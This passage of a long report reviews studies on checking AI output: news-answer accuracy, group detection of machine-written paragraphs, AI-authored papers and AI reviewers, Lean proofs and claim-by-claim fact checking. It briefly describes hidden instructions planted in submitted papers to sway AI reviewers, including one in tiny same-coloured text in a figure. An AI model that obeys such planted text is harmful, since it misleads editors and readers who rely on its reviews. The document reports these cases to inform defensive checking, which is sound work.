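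The EBU measures progress by comparing the BBC's own ratings in the two rounds, because the first study involved only the BBC and its overall figure of 51% is not comparable with the second study's 45%. In the BBC's ratings, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237, a drop that chance is unlikely to explain. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could easily be chance.

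The test changed between the rounds. The BBC first used paid versions of three assistants and later used free ones, which may have hidden some improvement. But the organisers of the larger study had to choose their questions further in advance, so fewer were about fast-moving stories, which are harder for assistants. This may have made the improvement look bigger than it was.

### Checks in 2026

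The 2025 figures describe products that companies have since replaced. ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o during the test but had moved to GPT-5 by 16 October 2025, before the EBU published its results. Markowska (2026) reports in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* that a Polish replication presented in January 2026 produced similar results. Markowska's organisation carried out the replication.

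From mid-July 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that the answers were usually right, but some were out of date and some changed from day to day. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models correctly gave 2025 on some days and wrongly gave 2022 on others. The EBU study collected one answer per assistant to each question in each set, so it could not detect this kind of inconsistency.

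Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) describes two tests run before the American elections of November 2026. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, found at least one factual error in almost 40% of answers from eight models. The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers from seven chatbots. The questions and models differed, and the news agency that publicised Forum AI's figure did not explain how the company scored answers, so it is unclear from these reports how much of the gap comes from a stricter definition of an error.

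Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the non-profit had partly used a programming interface, where some of Claude's safeguards might not have been active. The non-profit replied that it had compared both forms of access and found similar results. This objection applies less to the EBU study, because its staff questioned the same free versions that the public uses.

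## Groups discussing which paragraph a machine wrote

The EBU study couldn't show whether discussing an answer with colleagues makes a journalist's verdict more accurate, because nobody knew in advance which answers were wrong. Two experiments with news paragraphs could measure accuracy directly. The researchers asked reviewers who wrote each paragraph, and they knew the right answers because they had inserted the machine-written text themselves.

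### Crowd workers and freelance writers

For *Does Human Collaboration Enhance the Accuracy of Identifying LLM-Generated Deepfake Texts?* (2023), Uchendu, Lee and colleagues took the first three paragraphs of 50 news articles, mostly about politics. In each article, they replaced one of the three at random with text from GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 continued from the preceding paragraph, or from the headline if the first paragraph was being replaced. A second model then selected the generated paragraph that followed most naturally. Reviewers had to identify the generated paragraph, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

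The first reviewers were crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. One set of workers judged the articles alone and was right 45.0% of the time. A second set saw the first set's choices before making its own and was right 51.4% of the time. The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). The workers never talked to one another. Each task paid $0.60, or double for a correct answer.

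The other reviewers were 18 writers and editors from the freelancing website Upwork. They first judged the articles alone, then discussed them on Zoom in six randomly chosen groups of three, with a researcher moderating. Accuracy rose from 56.1% to 68.9%. The meetings lasted 1.5 to 3 hours and the freelancers charged $25 to $35 an hour, so each meeting cost roughly $110 to $315, or about $2 to $6 per article.

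The writers improved twice as much as the crowd workers, but they were also more skilled and better paid, and they had already judged the same articles once. The difference therefore doesn't show that live discussion is twice as useful as seeing other people's answers.

When the writers chose correctly, they cited incoherence and breaches of common sense as reasons much more often in groups than alone. Grammatical errors were a poor clue, because reviewers cited them for wrong choices as well as right ones.

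### Freelancers with and without a chatbot

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with 49 Upwork freelancers for *Collaborative Evaluation of Deepfake Text with Deliberation-Enhancing Dialogue Systems*, published at the 2026 ICWSM conference on web and social media. They used 14 three-paragraph articles. One paragraph in each was machine-written, by GPT-2 in seven articles and by the newer GPT-3.5 in the other seven. Some of the errors in these paragraphs were easy to see. For example, in an article about Andrew Cuomo's handling of Covid-19, GPT-2's paragraph placed him at a hospital treating an Ebola patient.

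The freelancers judged all 14 articles alone, then discussed the same articles by text chat in groups of two or three. Each person submitted their own final answer, whether or not the group agreed. The researchers randomly assigned ten of the 20 groups to have a chatbot, DeepFakeDeLiBot, in the conversation.

The chatbot prompted discussion but had no information about which paragraph was the correct answer. It compared the last five messages with a database of earlier group conversations, some from DeliData, a collection of discussions about a logic puzzle. It found the five closest matches and chose the prompt from them that a classifier predicted would help the group most. A small language model then adapted the wording to the people and paragraphs in the current discussion. The chatbot might ask, for instance, why a particular paragraph stood out.

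Accuracy rose from 45.8% when people answered alone to 54.8% after discussion without the chatbot, and from 48.9% to 57.4% with it. In each half of the experiment, people gave 30 more correct answers after discussion, or got about 1.2 more articles right per person.

After discussion, the chatbot groups were 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the other groups, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.48). The freelancers in the chatbot groups had also been three points ahead when they worked alone, so there is no sign that the chatbot improved accuracy. But the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Even if every answer were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −5 to +10 points.

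When groups had the chatbot, they talked more and agreed with each other more often. People sent an average of 6.2 messages per article with it and 4.9 without it, and all members of a group gave the same answer on 95% of articles with it and 85% without it. A manager might have taken these changes as signs that the groups were working better. Lee and colleagues found that the chatbot often asked its questions after a group had already settled on an answer, and that some groups ignored it or moved too fast for it to contribute.

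The researchers estimated the freelancers' total pay at $7,350, assuming three hours each. That implies $50 an hour, but they report hiring only people who asked for $30 to $35, which would make the total $4,410 to $5,145. At $50 an hour, a group of three cost $450, or about $32 per article, including the time its members spent working alone.

### Discussion or a second look

| Reviewers | Alone | With others | Same people both times? |
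|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers who saw earlier answers (Uchendu and colleagues) | 45.0% | 51.4% | No |
| Freelance writers talking on Zoom (Uchendu and colleagues) | 56.1% | 68.9% | Yes |
| Freelancers in text chat (Lee and colleagues) | 45.8% | 54.8% | Yes |
| Freelancers in text chat with a chatbot (Lee and colleagues) | 48.9% | 57.4% | Yes |

In both live experiments, the groups discussed articles that their members had already judged alone, so by the second round people had practised the task and had time to think again. Neither experiment included people who judged the articles twice without talking, so the gains could come from either the discussion or the second look. The crowd workers in the second set were new to the articles, which removes this problem, but they saw other people's choices without discussing them. Their gain was also the smallest and least certain of the four.

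Lee and colleagues report strong statistical evidence that accuracy rose between rounds (p = 0.0004 without the chatbot and 0.0013 with it), but their tests can't show why. The tests also assume that each person's answer is independent. People in the same group had just talked and usually gave the same answer, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values imply. Having another 24 freelancers judge the articles twice on their own would have shown whether discussion caused the rise, at a cost of $3,600 ($150 each).

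A group can also gain from voting without discussion. Suppose three writers who are each right 56.1% of the time vote independently, their wrong votes divide evenly between the two human paragraphs, and a random choice settles any three-way split. Their vote would be right 64.5% of the time. On these assumptions, voting alone would give about two-thirds of the gain the writers got from discussion. If the writers tended to be fooled by the same paragraphs, the vote would probably help less.

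Voting explains less of the gain in Lee and colleagues' experiment. Judging by the numbers of people and groups, 11 of the 20 groups were pairs, and a pair that settles disagreements at random is no more accurate than one person. By the same calculation, voting alone would give an accuracy of about 48% without the chatbot and 52% with it, but the freelancers achieved 55% and 57%. The extra accuracy must have come from something else, such as the discussion or the second look.

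Even if discussion clearly helped with this task, it might not help with checking facts. An Ebola patient in an article about Covid-19 is a noticeable inconsistency that would matter in any review, but a wrong date in a fluent sentence offers no such clue. The reviewers also knew that exactly one paragraph in three was machine-written, which no editor would know about an ordinary submission. GPT-2 and GPT-3.5 are old models, and newer ones probably make fewer of the mistakes that revealed their text as machine-written.

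### A facilitator for groups with scattered information

Everyone in these groups read the same three paragraphs, so members had few facts to tell one another, though they could share their skill at spotting clues. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) studied groups whose members started with different facts, asking 138 groups of three strangers to choose the best of three candidates for a university job.

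Each candidate had ten attributes, rated average, good or exceptional, and the best candidate was the one rated exceptional on the most attributes. All three people saw the same four attributes, and each also saw two that the others could not. Each person's information pointed to a different candidate. Psychologists call this kind of task a hidden profile, because the group can find the right answer only if its members combine what they know. Groups often fail because they spend their time on facts everyone already has.

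A third of the groups had no facilitator. In the others, the language model GPT-5 followed the text chat and scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100. It could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member to contribute, or argue for another candidate if the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It sent a message only when the highest score was above 70. Messages went privately to each person in one version and to the whole group in the other. The model could read the conversation but not the candidates' ratings, so it had no access to the answer.

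Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (33%) chose correctly, no better than if each group had guessed at random. With each of the two kinds of facilitator, 26 of 46 groups (57%) chose correctly. For each kind, the difference from groups without a facilitator is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.022).

Part of the gain may have come from agreement alone. Córdova and colleagues counted a decision as correct only if all three people chose the right candidate, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously. The facilitator may therefore have persuaded a third person to join two who were already right, as well as helping groups work out the answer.

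The conversations give some evidence that groups with a facilitator exchanged more facts. Six of the right candidate's attributes were private, and groups without a facilitator mentioned an average of 1.7 of them. The average was 1.9 when the facilitator sent private messages and 2.3 when it sent shared ones, and only the second increase was statistically significant. Even with shared messages, groups left out more than half of these facts on average. A panel checking a generated text could have every reviewer write down what they found, with the source, before the discussion starts, so that it doesn't rely on conversation to bring out the facts.

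The researchers paid participants $2.80 each plus a possible $1.50 bonus, for a total of about $1,460 across the 414 participants whose results counted. They excluded another 48 groups, usually because someone never cast a final vote, but a workplace can't discard a panel when one member drops out.

The hiring facilitator and DeepFakeDeLiBot both made groups more likely to agree, and neither had the right answer. The hiring groups had facts to uncover, which may be why only they made measurably better decisions with a facilitator. But the two experiments also used different models, tasks and kinds of prompt. Córdova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a language-model facilitator increased information sharing without reliably improving accuracy, so having facts to uncover may not be enough.

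### Why studies of human groups disagree

Long before language models were involved, researchers debated whether people judge better after hearing from others. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) is often cited for the pessimistic view. In the study, 144 students in groups of 12 estimated quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. They answered each question five times without talking to each other. Between answers they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing about the others.

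Students who saw other people's estimates gave estimates that were closer together. The groups' combined estimates did not get significantly worse, and their error fell slightly, although the result is sometimes cited as evidence that social influence makes groups less accurate. Lorenz and colleagues worried that the estimates had become less varied without becoming much more accurate as a group, while the students had become more confident. An outsider who saw 12 similar answers might trust them too much.

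A formula that Lorenz and colleagues use explains how this can happen:

collective error = average individual error − diversity

Collective error is the squared distance between the group's average and the truth. Individual error is the squared distance between one person's estimate and the truth, and diversity is the average squared distance between people's estimates and the group's average. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 60, 90 and 120. Their average is 90, so the collective error is 100. The average individual error is 700 and diversity is 600.

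If each person then moves halfway towards the average, the guesses become 75, 90 and 105. The average is still 90 and the collective error is still 100, but the average individual error has fallen to 250 and diversity to 150. Farrell (2011) stressed this benefit to individuals in a reply titled *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) answered with a warning about "collective tunnel vision". Both sides can be right, because convergence helps a person who wants a better answer for themselves but may not help someone who collects answers from the whole group.

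The best-known evidence for discussion comes from *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2017; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2018). Navajas, Niella and colleagues asked 5,180 people at a live event eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them. Finally, everyone answered all eight again.

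The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. The experiment included four questions that nobody discussed, a control that the studies of machine-written paragraphs lack. Answering these again without discussion reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%, although a second look might help someone rereading an article more than someone guessing a number in 20 seconds.

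Navajas and colleagues found that one group's agreed answer was no more accurate than the average of its five members' first answers. Discussion improved accuracy only when they combined the answers of at least three groups. It made people within a group more alike but moved different groups in different directions, so some of their errors cancelled out in the average. The agreed answers were also less biased than the averages of the members' first guesses, which suggests that discussion can sometimes remove a shared error that would remain however many people were averaged.

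The two experiments differed in what people exchanged and in how the researchers combined the answers. Students in Lorenz and colleagues' experiment saw only numbers, while groups in Navajas and colleagues' experiment could explain their reasoning. In a follow-up with 100 people, participants rated sharing arguments as the most important way they had reached agreement. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015), however, cites earlier work in which feedback improved accuracy whether it consisted of statistics or arguments.

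The starting answers also matter. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four sets of experimental data covering 2,885 people. They found that the effect of hearing from others depended jointly on how people's first estimates were distributed and how far influence was concentrated in a few people. In *Reply to Bruggeman*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) write that when no one person dominates, a group's average can improve if the more accurate members hold more firmly to their own estimates.

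These results concern numbers, and reviewers can't average their choices of paragraph. They can still use Navajas and colleagues' design by having several small groups discuss a text separately and then vote. Whether this is more accurate than a silent vote depends on the kind of mistakes reviewers make. If errors are independent and divide evenly between the wrong paragraphs, nine writers who are each right 56.1% of the time would choose correctly in 82% of silent votes. Three groups of three, each right 68.9% of the time after discussion, would choose correctly in 80%, so the meetings would take time without improving accuracy.

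Discussion is more useful when most reviewers would make the same mistake, because a vote without discussion would confirm it, while one person with a good reason might change the others' minds. Uchendu et al. and Lee et al. compared groups with the average individual rather than with a vote on the members' first answers. Both teams have released their data, so other researchers could compare discussion with voting without recruiting participants.

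## Peer review of research papers written by AI

In peer review, experts in a field decide whether a paper is good enough for a conference or journal to publish, judging whether it is correct, new, important and clearly written. There is no answer known in advance to check their decisions against, so they are usually compared with the judgments of other experts. The researchers who inserted machine-written paragraphs into news articles, by contrast, knew which paragraphs were machine-written.

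### How often expert committees agree

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice tested how consistent its experts are. In 2021 the organisers picked 10% of submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees, without telling the committees. Each committee normally had at least three reviewers, plus an area chair who led the discussion and recommended a decision. The reviewers wrote reviews, the authors replied, and the reviewers then discussed the paper.

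In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report that the two committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of 882 papers (23.0%). If the committees had accepted papers at random at the same overall rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. Cohen's kappa is about 0.34, well below the 0.6 that a common rule of thumb treats as acceptable. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time.

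Some of this disagreement was mild. The organisers later showed the area chairs and their supervisors the other committee's reviews, and received comments on 99 of the 203 papers. Respondents considered the paper borderline in 48% of the responses, stood by the original decision in 45%, and thought the other committee had been right in only 7%. But in some cases one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

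Discussion barely increased agreement between the committees. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 before the authors' replies and the discussion, and 0.586 afterwards. This fits Navajas and colleagues' finding that discussion can move separate groups in different directions.

The first experiment, in 2014, gave similar results. The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (25.9%). Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, estimate that about half the variation in scores came from opinions particular to one reviewer, after correcting for how harsh or lenient each reviewer was. They also found that higher scores predicted more citations over the following seven years for rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, but not for accepted papers. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good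 ones, although citations measure attention better than quality.

### A conference for AI authors

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI system as its main author. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, describe how they ran the reviewing, which began with a model jury:

1. The conference received 315 submissions, and the organisers rejected 62 because they were incomplete.
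2. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 separately scored the other 253 from 1 to 6, using NeurIPS guidelines.
3. The 79 papers with an average score of at least 4.0 each went to a human expert, who did not see the models' reviews.
4. The organisers considered both kinds of review and accepted 48 papers, or 19% of the complete submissions.

Bianchi and colleagues first used papers from another conference to adjust the models' instructions so that the scores would track those of human reviewers. The three models still differed widely.

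| Model | Average score | Average gap from the human expert's score (79 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

Taking a simple average gave Gemini's high scores a lot of influence. A paper that GPT-5 and Claude both scored 3, a borderline rejection, would still reach the human stage if Gemini gave it a 6. The experts seem to have scored the 79 papers much lower than the models did. If Gemini always scored papers higher than the experts, a gap of 2.73 on a scale that stops at 6 means the experts' average was at most about 3.3.

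No expert read the 174 papers that the models rejected, so the conference can't show how many of them were good. Having experts review a random sample of 30 would have given a rough estimate.

The models were good at comparing one part of a paper with another. One model noticed that a statistic was 0.0148 in the text but 0.005 in a table. In another paper, all three models found that the abstract did not match the contents. Models and people sometimes made the same criticism, for example that a transport study covered only two overlapping lines at off-peak times. But Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless" when the human expert thought that its experiments looked incomplete, or that the good results might have been cherry-picked. Human reviewers also found some of the work technically correct but uncreative. These examples suggest that models and people could divide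 the work of reviewing, but Bianchi and colleagues selected them and did not count how many problems each kind of reviewer found.

The organisers also ran two automated checks. One searched for hidden instructions to AI reviewers about what to write, and found them in two submissions, neither of which the conference accepted. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes the same trick in a journal paper, where the instruction was inside a figure, in tiny type the same colour as the graph around it. The publisher retracted the paper.

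The other check extracted the title of each reference, searched the web for it, and flagged the reference if nothing matched. It flagged at least one reference in 142 of the 253 papers (56%). Some flags may have been false alarms, since a real but obscure source can be hard to find online. A match shows only that the source exists, so someone still has to read it to find out whether it supports the claim, as in Rashkin and colleagues' test.

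Invented references are much rarer in established journals, but they are becoming more common. Retraction Watch reported on an audit by Topaz and colleagues of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. About one in 277 papers from early 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023.

### Review by people who had studied the same question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used reviewers who knew the subject far better than a typical conference reviewer. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question as an agent that could run experiments, search the web and write up its results without step-by-step instructions. It had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors for each question. An author of each original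 paper then reviewed the agent's version on a NeurIPS form.

Both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They rated their confidence 4 and 5 out of 5.

The paper that scored 2 asked whether researchers can control a language model's personality traits separately by changing its weights. The reviewer, David Africa, objected that the agent had hand-picked its five main traits without a principled reason. He also thought its main measure might be circular. The agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as formality, and then measured the trait by counting words typical of it. The model could pick up the vocabulary without changing in any deeper way.

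The other question was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He also recognised that the detector the agent recommended instead was the work of two earlier teams. Both reviewers found the writing hard to follow.

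Kirgis and colleagues say this kind of grading takes days per review, which is why they studied only two papers. Spending that long allowed the reviewers to raise unusually specific objections. A reviewer from a neighbouring field might well have accepted the borrowed detector as new.

While it was working, the agent also collected reviews from language models. These raised many of the same objections. One pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not show that nothing could work. But the models listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agent usually responded by adding caveats or narrowing its claims. The agent's own reviewing model never recommended acceptance. This may reflect good judgement, but Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that a model that rejected everything would have had the same record on two bad papers.

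The human reviewers were not neutral. They knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Africa wrote in an aside that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". Both reviewers were also co-authors of the study, whose core team includes people known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of human control. Having them also review a human attempt at the same question, without telling them which was which, would have helped to separate bias from a fair verdict. Still, both papers ran over the nine-page limit, for which NeurIPS would have rejected them unread, and bias can't explain that.

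Blind review removes these biases, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can still submit many AI-written papers, announce the acceptances and never mention the failures. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, a paper that one committee rejected had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other. At that rate, a developer that submitted ten such papers would have about an 80% chance of at least one acceptance. An acceptance therefore means little unless the developer says how many papers it submitted. In 2025, the company Sakana AI disclosed that it had submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a conference workshop, and that one had scored above the acceptance threshold.

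### 722 mathematical manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The manuscripts form 372 families, each of which can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

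The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI revised 14 more, in some cases to repair a proof. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, the company said that it had found the problems in an internal audit, and a representative said that it had published about half the results without full verification. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspected people would find more errors.

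The 17 withdrawals and revisions out of 722 can't be treated as an error rate, because one day was far too short for anyone to check the rest. International Business Times noted that mathematicians had not confirmed the most prominent claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in computer science. Experts usually need months or years to accept a major result. OpenAI had consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about the release, but the panel had not endorsed the findings.

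Poor writing slows checking. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. He couldn't tell from it whether the proof was right.

### What a Lean proof settles

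OpenAI tried to reduce this work by translating many of the proofs into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. If each family has one main result, about 216 main results had no Lean version. One expert spending a week on each would need more than four years to check them.

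Where a Lean proof exists, Lean confirms that the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions. It catches a sign error that breaks the argument, however long the proof is. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post by the company noze about an earlier OpenAI release, lists what can still go wrong. A file can add an assumption in place of something it should prove, or contain a placeholder that lets an unproved step through. Lean has a command that lists the assumptions behind a theorem, so a reviewer can find these problems quickly.

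It is harder to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the text. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly two, such as 11 and 13. Suppose someone formalises it as "for every number n, there are primes p and q, both larger than n, that differ by at most two". This version doesn't require p and q to be different, so any prime larger than n can be paired with itself, and the statement follows easily from the ancient result that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would accept the proof, but the conjecture would remain unsolved.

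Someone who understands both Lean and the relevant branch of mathematics therefore has to compare the formal statement, and every definition it uses, with the claim in the manuscript. This is usually much less reading than the whole proof.

Lean doesn't check whether a result is new, either. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, said "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Those proofs would have passed a formal check.

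### Language models as first reviewers

Conferences had more papers than their reviewers could comfortably handle even before releases on this scale. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, received 19,814 submissions for 2026 and needed about 80,000 reviews. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) tested whether models could help, using 165 of those submissions and two models that read both figures and text, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large.

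Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers. Some changed a number in the abstract or introduction, so a speed-up might be 2.5 times at the start and 2.25 times in the results. Others reversed a conclusion or misdescribed a figure. A reviewer could find nearly all of them just by comparing parts of the paper. Alharbi counted an error as detected only if a review identified both where it was and what was wrong.

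When asked for an ordinary review, the models caught 12.1% of the errors. Adding a one-sentence instruction to check the paper's claims against its results, tables and figures raised this to 22.2%. The instruction takes almost no effort to add and is worth including when using a model this way, but the models still missed more than three-quarters of the errors.

Having the figures made the models worse at finding errors, and half of the reviews written without access to the figures described them anyway. The models' scores were not much use for sorting papers. Human reviewers gave clear rejections an average of 3.4 out of 10 and clear acceptances 6.8. The models' averages were between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group, including the clear rejections.

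The audit had no human reviewers looking for the same errors, so it doesn't show that people would have done better. It also doesn't report a false alarm rate, and some of the gain from the extra instruction may have come with more mistaken objections. Pixtral-Large decided whether each review, including its own, had found an error, although 92.1% of the 63 decisions checked matched human judgment. Both models are far weaker than the best models of 2026.

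A stronger model did much better on a similar test. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had a language model insert 1,164 contradictions into copies of 257 conference papers. Their reviewing system, which uses Claude Sonnet 4, outlines a paper, rereads it in detail, and then writes a review. It wrote four reviews of each paper, and a contradiction counted as found if any of the four mentioned it. The system found more than 70% of the contradictions that affected a paper's main claims.

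It did much worse on real mistakes. Teo and colleagues also ran it on papers withdrawn because of an error. It identified the stated error in 16% of them, or 26% if similar concerns are counted. Most of these papers were in mathematics and physics, while the system was built for machine learning, which may explain part of the drop. Planted errors are probably also easier to find, because each one contradicts something else in the paper, whereas a false step in a proof may be consistent with everything around it. In a sample of 50 planted contradictions, human raters also thought that about a third didn't fit the surrounding text.

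These results support giving a model's objections to a human reviewer, who can check whether two numbers really are inconsistent, but not letting a model declare a paper free of serious errors. Suppose half of all submissions contain a serious error, and a model finds the error in 22% of those papers without raising any false alarms. Of the papers in which it finds nothing, 44% would still contain a serious error.

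## The price of checking long answers and professional work

Most long answers mix true statements with false ones, and a single verdict doesn't show which are false. Reviewers can be more precise if they split the answer into single claims and look up each one, as Elangovan and colleagues recommend. This takes time, and with professional work the reviewer's time can cost far more than the model's.

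### One claim at a time

Many later checkers build on a procedure that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) set out in *FActScore*:

1. Split the answer into short statements that each contain one piece of information.
2. Look up each statement in a source that readers trust, such as Wikipedia.
3. Mark it as supported, not supported or irrelevant to the question.
4. Divide the number of supported statements by the total.

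Here is a short answer adapted from one in the paper, with an error added: "Mary I was Queen of England and Ireland from July 1553. She was the daughter of Henry VIII and his second wife, Catherine of Aragon."

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Mary I was Queen of England | Supported |
| Mary I was Queen of Ireland | Supported |
| Mary I's reign began in July 1553 | Supported |
| Mary I was the daughter of Henry VIII | Supported |
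| Mary I was the daughter of Catherine of Aragon | Supported |
| Catherine of Aragon was Henry VIII's second wife | Not supported (she was his first) |

Five of the six claims pass, a score of 83%. A reviewer who judged whole sentences would have passed one of the two. The score also depends on how finely someone splits the text. If someone counted the two kingdoms as one claim and the two parents as another, three of four claims would pass, or 75%.

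All claims have equal weight, so a mistake about a queen's mother counts as much as a mistake about a drug dose. Omissions aren't counted. The paper's own paragraph about Mary doesn't contain the error about Catherine, but it says that Mary lost her place in the line of succession without explaining how she regained it and became queen. All its claims could pass despite this crucial omission.

Min and colleagues asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people and hired freelancers to check them against Wikipedia. The biographies averaged 26 to 41 claims, depending on the system, and each cost about $4 to check. At the freelancers' rates of $15 to $25 an hour, that implies 10 to 16 minutes of work. Wikipedia supported 42.5% of InstructGPT's claims, 58.3% of ChatGPT's and 71.5% of Perplexity's. The versions tested are now more than three years old.

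Two freelancers separately checked a tenth of the material. They agreed 96% of the time on InstructGPT's claims, 90% on ChatGPT's and 88% on Perplexity's. If both used the three labels at the overall rates, Cohen's kappa would be about 0.93 for InstructGPT and 0.73 for Perplexity, compared with 0.34 for the two NeurIPS committees. Reviewers evidently agree much more about whether Wikipedia supports a single claim than about whether a paper should be published.

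When the researchers re-examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims, they found that the freelancers had mislabelled three. Another five were subjective, and in one case Wikipedia contained contradictory information.

### Handing the lookup to a model

To avoid paying $4 per answer, Min and colleagues built an automatic version of the check. It retrieves passages from Wikipedia and uses a language model to classify each claim as true or false. They used it on 6,500 biographies, which would have cost $26,000 to check by hand.

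They report that the automatic scores came within two percentage points of the human ones, but only when using the best version of the checker for each system. The version that used ChatGPT as the checker gave ChatGPT's biographies 65.1%, compared with the human score of 58.3%, mostly because it passed unsupported claims. Another version gave 58.7%, even though it was worse at judging individual claims, because the claims it wrongly passed and wrongly rejected roughly cancelled out.

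An accurate average score is therefore weak evidence that a checker can find errors. Labelling each claim by coin toss would give an average score of 50%, only 8.3 points from the human score for ChatGPT, but the labels would not help anyone correct a biography.

SAFE, a checker from 2024, replaced Wikipedia with web searches so that it could check answers on many more subjects. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), a language model splits the answer into claims, sends search queries for each one, and judges the claim from the results. Before searching, it rewrites each claim so that the claim makes sense on its own, according to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026). In the example above, "she" would become "Mary I".

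Searching costs money too. Because of a limited budget, *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google searches with a search of Wikipedia. The Wikipedia version's counts of supported claims per answer correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, but its counts of unsupported claims, which matter more to someone looking for errors, correlated at only 0.82.

VeriScore, also from 2024, extracts only verifiable claims, so opinions don't count as errors. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it with GPT-5 and takes the harmonic mean of two measures. The first is the share of claims that the evidence supports. The second is the number of supported claims divided by the number expected in a good answer, capped at 1. If a good answer about Mary needed ten supported claims, the short answer above would score 0.83 on the first and 0.5 on the second, for a harmonic mean of 0.63. This penalises short answers but doesn't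 account for which claims are missing, so an answer containing only ten supported facts about Mary's childhood would get full marks.

Splitting can also make a true claim false by dropping a qualifier. "The largest bank in the country by number of branches" may be true, while "the largest bank in the country" is false. *TriQua* (2026), which compares checkers with human judgements, tests whether the checkers preserve such qualifiers, and describes checking without splitting as a strong alternative for short, complex claims. The cost of checking a long answer depends mainly on the number of claims, and *Embedding Trust* (2025) notes that most methods of this kind need several model calls per answer and scale poorly with length. *ElementCheck* describes VeriFastScore, which addresses this problem by training a small model to extract and verify all the claims in roughly one pass.

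### Experts grading whole pieces of work

A legal memo or a sales presentation can be useless to the client even if every claim in it is supported. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI therefore had experts judge complete pieces of work for *GDPval*. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from their own jobs in 44 occupations. Many of the deliverables were slide decks, spreadsheets or other files.

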